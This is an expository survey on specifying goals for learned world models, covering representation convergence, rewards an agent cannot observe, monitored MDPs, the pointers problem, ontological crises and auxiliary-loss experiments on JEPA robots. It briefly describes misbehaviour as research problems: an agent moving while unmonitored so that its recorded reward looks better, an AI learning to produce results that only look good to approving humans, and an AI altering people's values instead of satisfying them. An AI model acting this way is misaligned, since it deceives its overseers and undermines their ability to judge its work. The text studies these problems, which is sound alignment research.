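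Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate such scores. Very wide representations look similar by chance when there are few test items. Deep models also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched captions, and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

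Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured similarity in overall geometry with linear CKA and Procrustes distance. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to which, and that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging.

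*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong distinction. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, whereas the geometric measures also depend on the distances between them. The paper therefore introduces a large-scale measure that ignores distances. It finds, for each model, the network of links that joins all 1,024 items with the least total length, then counts the links that two models have in common. After correction for chance, the overlap was still significant for all 204 pairs of models. Pairs that shared more neighbours also tended to share more links, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

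Agreement was much weaker when the distances also had to match. In one setting, where a 1% difference in the relative length of a link cut its contribution to about 37%, the scores fell to between 5% and 6% of their earlier values. The tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as the test became stricter, which is more telling than the lower scores because any stricter test lowers them.

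Neither result settles whether a planner's model represents the variable its goal requires. Two models can represent the same variables but disagree about distances, for example if one gives more weight to colour and the other to shape. They can also agree about neighbours when only one represents the goal variable, as when both place pictures of cubes near each other but only one encodes which way each cube faces. Tests of overall similarity therefore cannot replace fitting a readout to the goal variable.

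Agreement is also weaker for fine detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap between image and text models drops as the collection of test items grows. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a terrier may be other dogs in a small collection, but in a very large one they might be terriers in a similar pose, which a model needs much finer distinctions to pick out. Image and text models agree on broad classes almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but they agree less on the ordering within a class. Richer captions improve the match, though the gain levels off before the captions reach their full length.

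*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that, among newer models, more capable ones still match better across images and text, as long as the captions are clean and informative. In some cases, models trained separately on images and text match better than models trained to match the two. But they match much less well than pairs of models that work with the same kind of data.

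Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the criteria used in four such studies from strongest to weakest and puts neighbour overlap near the weak end. Much of the surviving evidence for convergence therefore comes from a test that is relatively easy to pass.

### A shared world or shared data

Convergence between today's models might not show how other minds would categorize the world. Critics of the hypothesis argued in 2026 that current models would converge even if the world had no natural set of categories, because neural networks tend toward similar simple solutions when they learn from similar data. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take and language models from what people chose to write, so both learn about the same human-scale world of dogs, chairs and cars. A model trained only on simulations of quantum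 systems or on the distribution of galaxies might develop quite different categories.

A defender can reply that any such differences come from narrow data, and that a model trained on photographs, galaxies, proteins and everything else would arrive at one common set of variables. The critics doubt this because even the broadest dataset comes from instruments that people designed to measure what interested them, and because physical theories at different scales do not always fit together smoothly. For instance, treating light as rays works well for most lenses and mirrors but fails near the bright curves where rays bunch together, and physicists need new concepts to describe what happens there.

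Shared data is a convincing explanation for the results of the experiments with pictures and captions, which cannot separate the influence of the world from that of human choices. Other evidence is mixed. Models of molecules also learn more similar representations as they improve, even when their inputs are as different as strings of symbols and three-dimensional structures. Their data come from chemistry and depend less on everyday human categories, although chemists still chose which molecules to include. But small networks trained on the same problem in abstract algebra have learned different representations, even with the same design and the same order of training data.

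*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes an intermediate position, comparing concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. Learners may likewise arrive at the same concepts when they face similar environments and pressures. Such convergence would be real and useful, but a change in architecture or training could break it.

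This weaker hypothesis fits the evidence best. Under it, engineers have good reason to expect a robot trained on human photographs and text to represent crates, colours and people, though perhaps not the exact angle of a crate. They have much less reason to expect the same categories in a system that learned to run a chemical plant entirely from pressure and flow readings. Engineers might need only one line to add keeping the noise down for the neighbours to the robot's objective, but the plant controller could lack any variable for noise or neighbours.

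## Quantities no observation settles, and goals carried between models

A microphone would let the chemical plant's controller learn about noise, but no instrument can help with a goal about something that never affects an observation, such as whether a box is blessed when a blessing changes nothing. A different problem arises when a goal refers to a variable in someone else's model, or in a model the agent has since replaced. The agent can't pursue such a goal until it knows which part of its present model the goal refers to, and sometimes no part corresponds to it.

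### Rewards that leave no trace

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually receives its reward as a signal after each action. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) considers agents that care about things they don't perceive, like a donor in Dominica who helps save a life in Africa and never sees the result. Her first example shows that there are rewards of this kind that no agent can learn to pursue.

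In a warehouse version of the problem, a robot can perform either of two rituals over each box, and only one of them blesses it. The robot earns 1 point for each box it blesses but never learns its score. It observes the same thing whichever ritual it performs, so the two hypotheses about which ritual works predict every observation equally well. After a million boxes, the robot still has no evidence about which hypothesis is right, although they call for opposite behaviour. The robot gets a fresh choice with every box, so the problem doesn't come from irreversible mistakes.

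The robot can still act on its initial opinion. If it starts out 60% confident in the first ritual, it does best by always performing that one, and expects 0.6 points per box. But it will never improve with practice. Learning theorists measure this kind of failure as regret, the gap between an agent's score and the score of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. With even odds on the two rituals, the expected regret grows without limit by half a point per box, reaching 500 points after 1,000 boxes.

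An engineer might replace the hidden reward with its expected value, which is 0.5 for either ritual. Kosoy points out that this keeps the expected score the same but changes the regret. An agent that knew which ritual works would now also score 0.5 per box, so the regret falls to zero and the problem seems solved, although the robot is no better at blessing boxes.

### Rewards defined by what an experiment could show

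To avoid this, Kosoy attaches rewards only to differences that have observable consequences. She treats two situations as the same "instrumental state" if every course of action available to the agent would give the same probabilities of future observations in both. A blessed box and an ordinary one then count as the same state, so they must have the same reward. Instrumental states resemble the causal states of computational mechanics, but take the agent's actions into account.

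The reward must also satisfy two further conditions. States that would produce the same observations for a very long time must have nearly equal rewards. And if a state is observably the same as a lottery that gives state A with probability p and state B otherwise, its reward must be the lottery's average:

r(pA + (1 − p)B) = p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B)

The averaging condition rules out some goals that sound testable. Suppose a worker can test a carton's seal with heat or with pressure, but either test destroys the seal. The owner wants seals that would give the same result on both tests. In one batch, half the seals would pass both tests and half would fail both. In another, half would pass only the heat test and half only the pressure test. Every seal in the first batch meets the owner's goal and no seal in the second does. But in both batches half the seals pass whichever test the worker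 chooses, so no experiment on the seals can tell the batches apart.

A goal about the number of tests a seal would pass is allowed. The worker can toss a coin to choose a test, then record 2 if the seal passes and 0 if it fails. For a seal that would pass only one test, the record is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 1, the number of tests the seal would pass. Kosoy proves that for every reward that meets her conditions, there is some experiment, certain to end eventually, whose recorded result equals on average the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every experiment of this kind defines a reward that meets the conditions.

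The experiment may still be difficult or harmful under the theorem. Kosoy imagines Clippy, a fictional agent that wants paperclips, outside a closed box full of scrap metal and mice. Outside levers move machinery that can shape the metal. Clippy can open a shutter to see the result, but this makes the machinery thrash and ruin whatever it has made. Clippy therefore has to practise with occasional looks, then keep the shutter closed and trust that the paperclips are there.

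In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort balls by weight. Each ball is solid gold or solid silver, and the robot can see which, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. It sees the whole scene but can't tell whether it is sorting correctly until it weighs a ball. A single comparison is enough for every ball, unlike the sealed cartons in the warehouse, which each needed their own trial lift. Kosoy proves a bound on regret for problems like this, in which the agent sees the state but has to learn how the reward depends on it. Her algorithm alternates between ordinary work and running the experiment that estimates the reward.

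Her definition excludes some reasonable goals as well as the unlearnable ones. If a priest's words make a box blessed, the reward depends on the past and not on anything the robot could now observe about the box. Kosoy has a broader class of rewards for such cases. The robot can estimate these rewards only while it remembers what happened, so if it loses its list of blessed boxes, it might never be able to reconstruct the list.

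A harder case is a bodyguard robot that may have to block a bullet with its own body, after which it observes nothing more. All the situations that follow its destruction are the same instrumental state, so the reward can't depend on whether the person it was guarding survived. One of Kosoy's suggestions is to have an outside advisor guide the robot through decisions it can't recover from.

### When feedback is sometimes missing

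Engineers more often face rewards that an agent can observe only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it hears no complaint, but the spill is just as unwelcome. The paper's framework extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step, with a monitor that determines when the agent sees its reward.

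They show that an agent can choose a losing plan if it treats a missing reward as zero. In one small world, moving from B to A loses 10 points and moving back earns 2, while moving from B to C loses 1 and moving back earns 1. The best plan is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0. But an agent that can choose when someone monitors it may move to A unobserved and return under observation. It records 0 and then 2, and concludes that each round trip earns 2 points when it really loses 8.

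Parisi and colleagues compared five learning methods on three small grids. Only one learned the best behaviour on all three. It kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each place, and used that average whenever the reward was missing. They prove that this works if the agent can get everywhere, it can observe each reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never reports a false reward.

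If some rewards never become visible, the agent has to make an assumption about them. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have it assume the worst. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to an outcome the agent can never observe. After enough attempts, the agent stops trying the third path, even if it leads to a treasure worth more than the gold. They prove the first bound on how much experience an agent needs to learn the best policy under this assumption, and their algorithm learned faster than earlier ones on more than four dozen test problems.

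Assuming the worst gives the agent a definite policy but doesn't recover the goal. It assigns both rituals the lowest possible reward, so the robot has no reason to choose either. An agent can sometimes do better by generalising. Parisi and colleagues suggest that a robot might learn while washing dishes that spills are bad, then avoid them when watering plants, even though nobody ever monitors it on that task. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies this kind of generalisation, but gives a world where the agent never observes any reward as an example of a hopeless case.

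### Values that refer to a person's model

People care about many things they will never observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. Somebody who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smile, and may also care about the happiness of strangers far away. Wentworth also imagines paying to have one's name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, the customer might never find out, but would still have wanted it there.

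The plaque differs from a blessing because an inspector could have checked it before the launch. The pointers problem covers both cases, since it is only about what a person's latent variables correspond to. "Tree" seems to correspond to a real pattern, because looking at one tree gives information about others, as with a natural latent, and any capable predictor could learn that pattern. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are none, it is unclear what an assistant should do.

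If an AI tries to help a person by planning with that person's own world model, it inherits the model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Using the person's approval as the goal doesn't solve this, because people approve of what looks good to them, and an AI trained on their judgements may learn to produce results that only look good.

Watching what people do doesn't settle the matter either, because their choices depend on their estimates of the latent variables and don't show how they would choose with better estimates. Choices also don't show how much a person cares about variables they can't affect. Someone may care deeply about the welfare of people on another continent, but if none of their decisions affects those people, their decisions won't show it.

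### Variables computed only on demand

Wentworth borrows the idea of lazy evaluation from programming to explain how a small brain can have values about a large world. A program can define an infinite list with a rule that generates its entries, then compute only the entries requested. Similarly, a world model can contain rules that define far more variables than it could store, and compute only the few that a particular question requires.

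Choosing between options doesn't require computing the rest. Suppose a person's values are a sum over many parts of the world,

U = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

and a decision affects only X₃. The person can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore every other term. Wentworth's example is a stranger in Mumbai, whose happiness can be one of the terms although the person never estimates it.

Lazy evaluation makes it harder to say that a model does not represent a variable. Suppose the warehouse robot's latent state records the position and weight of every carton, and the robot has a physics routine that can work out whether a loaded shelf would survive an earthquake. No small readout could recover that answer from the latent state, so by the definition used so far the model doesn't represent it. Yet the robot can compute the answer whenever it needs to, and it can be given a goal about earthquake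 safety without any retraining.

The robot has to run the estimation routine each time it uses the variable. If the routine takes one second and the planner compares 300 candidate plans, each round of planning takes five extra minutes. A variable that the model represents directly would add almost no time. So even if a lazily defined variable already has a definition, estimating it may still be slow, and a planner may have to evaluate fewer plans or accept a rougher estimate.

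Computing a variable only when it is needed can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. The earthquake routine needs the cartons' weights, so it would be useless to a robot whose latent state left them out. Before retraining a model, an engineer should ask whether the model could compute the variable from what it already keeps. It could for the earthquake goal, but not for a goal about the angle of a cube whose yaw the encoder has lost.

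### Translating a goal for another mind

In a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski separates several difficulties that people had been discussing under one name:

- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to judge better than they do now.
- Nobody can write out human values in full, so designers need a short instruction that identifies them.
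- Many different combinations of values, beliefs and errors could explain the same behaviour.
- An AI's model may not contain the things that people value. Demski calls this ontology mismatch, and considers it the main subject of Wentworth's essay.
- An AI told to satisfy human values might find it easier to change those values than to satisfy them.

His main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition with many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all these problems and their connections but has no variable for depression. It ought to be better than people at relieving the suffering, but its model doesn't contain the thing they asked it to remove. It should not try to convince people that they are cured, and it would do poorly if it fell back on their cruder model.

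Demski doubts that seeking the best translation between the two models is quite the right approach, since there may be no good one. He suggests relying on people's own views about who knows best. A patient can reasonably believe that an outstanding psychiatrist is a better judge of the patient's depression, even without understanding how the psychiatrist judges it. Similarly, an AI could use whichever models people believe would track the things they care about. This avoids tying the AI to people's present understanding, but it works only as well as people can recognise expertise, which is hardest when the expert's concepts are unfamiliar.

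In some cases the AI's model already contains the answer, but in different terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its model might record what is at each position in space, while its owner thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault. A simple function can translate between the two by finding the diamond's position and checking whether it is inside the vault. The hard part is training the AI to report this result rather than what a person would conclude from the camera images. Both ways of answering agree whenever the person judges correctly, so those cases can't show which one the AI has learned. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world to a human's.

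Kosoy offers a more formal approach in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. She argues that a person doesn't have one fixed model, but a range of hypotheses about how the world might work, and that the person's values have to make sense under all of them. Her proposal is to define the goal in a deliberately loose base model. This model lists the things that matter and says which changes are possible, but leaves many probabilities open. Each detailed hypothesis comes with an interpretation map ι, which assigns each of its states s to a state of the base model. The reward for s is then

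R(s) = r(ι(s))

where r is the reward in the base model.

For the warehouse, the base model might specify only that crates have locations and can move between them. One hypothesis could add weight and friction, and another a sloping floor. The robot can learn which is right without changing its goal, because both include a rule for working out where the crates are. The rule must also match every change in a hypothesis to a change that is possible in the base model. If crates could never move by themselves in the base model, the robot couldn't consider a floor on which they slide.

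The agent can never revise the base model, so its designer has to decide in advance which concepts will survive whatever the agent learns. A base model that includes ghosts must allow for the possibility that none exist. If none do, every plan is equally good for them, so the agent chooses by its other values. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when two hypotheses differ only in unobservable ways, so the two rituals would be as much of a problem here as before.

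### When an agent replaces its own model

The same difficulty can affect a single agent over time. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is stated in terms of its ontology, the set of things and properties its model describes. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent trained in classical physics could have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by how the region's atoms move. A quantum model might not contain atoms as basic objects, so the agent would need another way to compute the temperature.

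Goals can be defined entirely in terms of sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people usually want changes in the world, for which any sensory signal is only a proxy. Kosoy's instrumental rewards partly return to observations. They depend on everything an agent could observe by experiment, so any model that predicts the results of experiments automatically gives them a value. But people rarely state goals in that form, so someone still has to translate those goals into it.

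De Blanc's method constructs a translation from the two models themselves. Each model has a finite number of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent observes in it. A function φ gives, for each new state s, the probabilities of the old states t to which it might correspond. The new utility is the average of the old one:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

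To find φ, the method also constructs a translation in the other direction. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same probabilities as the new model gives directly. The method applies a similar test to observations and adjusts both translations to minimise the total mismatch.

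De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five cells. The best translation from ten runs matched the two ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

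The ends of the corridor are an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached one. If its goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would go to the fourth cell, although whoever chose the goal might have wanted it to stay near the middle. The method matches the structure of the models without using the reason for the goal.

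Translating goals between models by matching their predictions may leave nothing to match when a goal concerns an unobservable property. Suppose a robot wants to ship only blessed boxes, which look and behave like ordinary ones, and nothing it does can change which boxes are blessed. Swapping the labels "blessed" and "ordinary" leaves every prediction the same, so a translation that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. After a change of model, the robot could end up wanting to ship only ordinary boxes.

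A finer model can also distinguish between outcomes that the old goal did not rank separately. Suppose an agent wants to be as far along a ten-position line as possible, then finds that each position consists of ten smaller ones. A direct translation of its goal makes it indifferent among the last ten, although most people would expect it to go to the very end. A translation that assigns probabilities can smooth out the steps between groups of ten, but only if smoothing happens to improve the mismatch score. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

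### The diamond maximiser

Diamonds are a useful test case because their definition seems exact. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, poses the problem of describing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given unlimited computing power. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The problem doesn't involve complex human values, but nobody had a satisfactory answer when the article appeared.

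A companion article, *ontology identification*, explains why. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory inputs. Some of these programs may contain a detailed model of the world, but they can store it in any format, and no general rule exists for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only lead it to put pictures in front of its camera.

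The article therefore imagines an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, the kind physicists believed in before they discovered the nucleus. Its programmers know exactly how the model represents a carbon atom, so they can write a function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then the agent observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses allows for nuclei, so the simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the outer universe that contains this computer and no longer values ordinary diamonds.

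The programmers wanted the agent to conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The article calls this the utility rebinding problem. Kosoy's loose base model suggests why the agent failed. The classical agent's basic concepts came with a complete but false theory of physics, and it could never give up the concepts or the theory. If its base model had included only the assumptions that carbon atoms exist and can bond, a nuclear hypothesis could have qualified, with a map from six-proton nuclei to carbon atoms.

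Even then, someone has to choose the map. An agent that has just discovered neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital's definition includes it, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have specified that. Learning more physics won't settle the question, because both answers fit the old definition equally well. The article compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that matter in people but not others. The agent could ask its programmers, if it can still identify them in its new model.

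A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings to think about flight, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering, and its goal would have to make sense at all of them. According to the article, problems will probably arise long before the agent discovers new physics, because it may first find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. The warehouse robot could have this problem after routine retraining. If the new encoder stores the crates' positions in different coordinates, an objective written for the old latent state will get those positions wrong, even though nothing about the crates has changed.

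### New physics and old goals

Some critics of strong orthogonality use these cases to argue for an alternative called the obliqueness thesis, which holds that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that agents don't all converge on the same values. They reason that more intelligent agents adopt more accurate ontologies, and that goals are naturally stated in terms of some ontology, so intelligence and goals are correlated. On this view, paperclips are a natural thing to want at roughly human intelligence, but an awkward category for an agent with a much better description of the world. Keeping the old goal would require an unnatural translation, and these critics don't think anyone has found a satisfactory one.

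They also put the point in terms of program length. If strong orthogonality were true, they say, the shortest program for an agent should be about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal. But some goals can reuse concepts that the intelligence already needs, which makes the combined program shorter. This shows that some goals fit a given mind better than others. Strong orthogonality denies that any goal adds more length than its own description, and the argument doesn't by itself show that the other goals do.

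An obvious reply is that people learn new physics without losing their goals. Students who take a course in quantum mechanics don't usually change their taste in art or stop wanting sex, even though the course radically changes their ontology, replacing definite particles with a mathematical object that assigns complex numbers to possible outcomes. Supporters of the obliqueness argument answer that other changes of belief, such as losing faith in an all-powerful and good creator, do alter people's goals, and that a physics course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. But if values change only when intelligence grows enormously, the cause may be something other than the new ontology.

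The examples on both sides are compatible, because students who learn quantum mechanics add a deeper level to their model and keep their variables for paintings and people, while believers who lose their faith remove a variable on which many of their values depended. Demski describes an extreme case, in which people explain honesty, diligence and care for their families as ways to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values, drop them and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. A commenter on Demski's essay objects that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and would survive. That is plausible for most people and most discoveries, but Demski argues that people whose morality did depend on ghosts might not trust their first reaction.

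A better model therefore threatens a goal mainly when it eliminates the goal variable or splits it into parts that the goal never distinguished. An agent can prevent the elimination by keeping its old concepts alongside the new ones, which takes extra memory and computation, but it can't avoid borderline cases this way. The aliens' paid worker would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip once engineers started building them out of unfamiliar materials, but could ask the aliens which ones they pay for. An agent that simply wants paperclips has nobody to ask, and two equally intelligent agents could settle the question differently.

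## Adding a goal variable to a trained model

Many missing variables have a clear meaning. For example, the distance between a robot's hand and a handle can be measured in centimetres. To give the robot a goal about this distance, an engineer only has to make the model represent it and the planner use it. The engineer can fit a readout to the latent states the model already produces, retrain the model so that its states hold the variable more precisely, or give the model another encoder. Fitting a readout takes by far the least work and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining can make the model represent other things less accurately.

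### Reading out what the model already has

Singh tested the fix that takes the least work in TwoRoom, a simulated world where an agent moves between two rooms through a door in the dividing wall. The world model was an 18-million-parameter reproduction of LeWorldModel. Its planner scored each plan as usual, by the plan's latent distance from the goal image. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

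The failures came from the score, not the predictor, whose predictions were still useful 75 steps ahead, three times the planning horizon. Latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units on the map, then levelled off, and beyond about 120 units it fell slightly. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve a plan's score, and in 26 of the 37 failed trials the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

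The latent state contained the agent's position almost exactly. A linear readout that Singh fitted to 350 labelled positions had an R² of 0.99 on 150 others. When the planner scored plans by the distance between decoded positions, the agent reached 88% of the distant goals. It succeeded in 31 trials that it had failed before and in every trial where it had already succeeded, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

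Singh then tried a score that needs no position labels. A small network learned to estimate how many steps separate two frames of the same recording, and the planner minimised the estimated number of steps to the goal. Success rose to 98%, although these estimates match straight-line distance less closely than decoded positions do. Their advantage is that they account for the wall. For pairs of places equally far apart, the network's estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, whereas the distance between decoded positions is small even when the goal is just behind the wall.

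Singh ran everything on a laptop processor and left the encoder and predictor unchanged. On the originally released LeWorldModel weights, however, the three scores gave success rates of 14% for latent distance, 70% for decoded position and 34% for estimated time. The time estimate did worse there because the planner has to apply it to predicted states, which differ more from encoded states in that model. A first version of the time-estimating network, trained only on encoded states, had a 74% higher error on predicted ones. Training on both kinds reduced this gap to 11%, and the 34% success rate comes from that version. A linear readout is less affected by unfamiliar inputs. These results come from one simple environment, with one training run per model and 50 trials per figure, so it is unclear which of the two new scores would do better elsewhere.

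A variable can be a poor score for plans even when its value is known exactly. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator in 16 robot tasks and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. The planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target state was five steps away, but 41% when it was twenty steps away. Distant goals often require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, and a short plan that begins the detour can score worse than one that makes no useful progress. With a learned model, intermediate targets taken from an expert's demonstration raised success on distant goals from 30% to 76%.

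A readout is the right repair for the warehouse goal of delivering the red crate, because the latent state already contains the crate's position. It can't help a robot whose latent state records the position of its hand only to within 4 cm when the goal requires accuracy to within 2 cm.

### Training the variable in

Hara and Suzuki dealt with that situation in a simulated task where a robot arm stacks cubes. Success required the hand to end within 2 cm of its target, but a linear readout of LeWorldModel's states had a typical error of 3.2 cm. Three larger encoders that other groups had already trained were also too imprecise, with errors between 2.1 and 4.0 cm.

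They therefore trained the model again with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that penalises it when a chosen variable cannot be read from its latent state. Leaving out the averaging over frames, the loss for a variable p is

loss = ordinary loss + λ (‖Wz − p‖² + ‖Wẑ − p‖²)

Here z is the encoder's state, ẑ is the predictor's state for the same moment, W is a linear readout trained along with the model, and λ is the weight of the extra term. The encoder and predictor share one readout, so both have to encode the variable in the same form. The readouts add fewer than 2,000 parameters to a model of 16 million. Hara and Suzuki discarded them after training, so the planner still used ordinary latent distance.

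With the hand as the only extra target and λ set to 1, the readout error fell to 0.14 cm, far inside the tolerance. The success rate also fell, from 30.1% to 28.8%, but that change is small enough to be chance. The success rate rose to about 35% when the loss also covered the cubes, and by about as much when the hand was the only extra target but λ was 0.03. The effects differed greatly between trials where the cubes began in place and only the hand had to move, and those where the robot had to carry a cube.

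| Variables in the auxiliary loss | All trials | Only the hand has to move | A cube has to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cubes | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Hand and cubes | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

The figures are changes in success rate, in percentage points. Wherever the loss includes the hand, the hand term has a weight of 1. Adding only one of the variables raised success in the trials that tested it and lowered success in the others. Across four manipulation tasks, the best choice of variables raised success by 3 to 5 points.

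Hara and Suzuki also tried a planner in which they trained only the predictor and kept the image encoder, DINOv2, frozen. Including the hand in the auxiliary loss raised success by 7.1 points, while including only the cubes lowered it by 7.7. The predictor already received the hand's position as an input, but its states didn't represent the position precisely enough until the position was also a training target.

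Gains from extra training can easily be mistaken for gains from an auxiliary loss. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA World Models*, trained released LeWorldModel weights for five more epochs, or passes through the data. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block, success started at 90% and rose by 3.6 points with an auxiliary readout of the physical state and by 4.9 points without one. They also found that an unchanged model's score could vary by as much as 26 points between evaluations with different random seeds.

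Hara and Suzuki's comparison avoids the first problem, because they trained the models with and without the auxiliary loss for the same ten epochs and used the same 2,000 trials for both. Their readout also covered the predictor's states, whereas Cheung and He's covered only the encoder's. But most of their results rest on a single training run per condition. When they repeated one stacking experiment with three different random seeds, the gains were 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points. So the results support the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

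### Why a better readout may not improve planning

As in the red crate example, latent distance adds up every difference between two states, but a readout can pick out a single variable. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first grows by 0.1 for each centimetre the hand moves, and the second measures the scene's brightness. A readout can recover the hand's position exactly by multiplying the first number by 10.

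Suppose one plan leaves the hand 1 cm from its target but casts a shadow that changes the brightness by 0.5. Its cost is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. Another plan leaves the hand 4 cm away with the brightness unchanged, and its cost is 0.4² = 0.16. The planner picks the second plan, which fails the 2 cm requirement, even though the state contains all the information needed to reject it.

Training that gives the hand more weight in the distance gives other variables relatively less, which may partly explain what happened in the stacking task. In the cube-carrying trials that both models failed, the model trained on the hand alone typically brought the hand closer to its target than the original model did (3.2 cm versus 5.1 cm) but left the cube farther away (11.1 cm versus 9.8 cm).

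This explanation is incomplete, though. When Hara and Suzuki added the hand to a planner built on another frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2, the readout error halved but success fell by 5.1 points. Giving the hand more weight in the distance did not undo the loss. The stacking model trained only on cubes also did worse at moving its hand, although its states recorded the hand more accurately. Hara and Suzuki do not determine the cause.

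A planner also needs different actions to produce noticeably different states. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training a small network to infer the action taken between two successive latent states. On three simulated tasks, the network's accuracy on real transitions predicted planning success much better than the world model's prediction error did. Accuracy on predicted transitions can be misleading, because the predictor receives the action as an input and its output may contain a trace of that action that real states lack.

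Some failures have little to do with precision. Hara and Suzuki's robot also had to put a pod into a coffee machine. In trials where only the hand had to move, 12% of its failures came from stopping slightly short of the target, compared with 57% in the stacking task. In the other coffee-machine failures, the hand never came close or moved away again. Training on the hand's position did not change the overall success rate in this task.

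The problem of scale disappears if the planner uses the readout itself as its score, as Singh's did. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trains an auxiliary readout of physical quantities and shows that it can serve as the planner's score. Hara and Suzuki kept latent distance so that the robot could still plan from a goal image alone. That makes sense for a robot that receives a different goal image for each task, but an engineer with one well-defined goal has little reason to discard the readout.

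### Damage to other variables

Fitting a readout changes none of the model's weights, so its other abilities stay the same. An auxiliary loss changes the latent state, which can make other variables harder to read out. In the stacking model trained only on the hand, the typical readout error for the bottom cube, which the hand never touches, grew from 0.96 cm to 3.49 cm. The share of images with an error above the 4 cm tolerance rose from 3% to 43%. The cube the hand carries became easier to locate, presumably because it moves with the hand.

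The harm also grew with the weight λ. In Hara and Suzuki's experiments, the success rate in trials that required moving a cube fell by 3.9 points at λ = 0.03, 7.0 points at 0.1 and 8.2 points at 1. Over the same range, the gain in the other trials shrank from 14.8 points to 5.9. The weight that gives the most accurate readout can therefore be a bad choice for the task.

Hara and Suzuki recommend including every variable on which success depends, and doing so never caused a statistically significant drop in any of their tests. This is good advice for a robot with one job but less reassuring for a robot with many, because they tested each model only on the task that supplied its training data. If the warehouse owner later asks for crates to face outwards, retraining for better hand positions may already have removed what little information the model held about the crates' angle.

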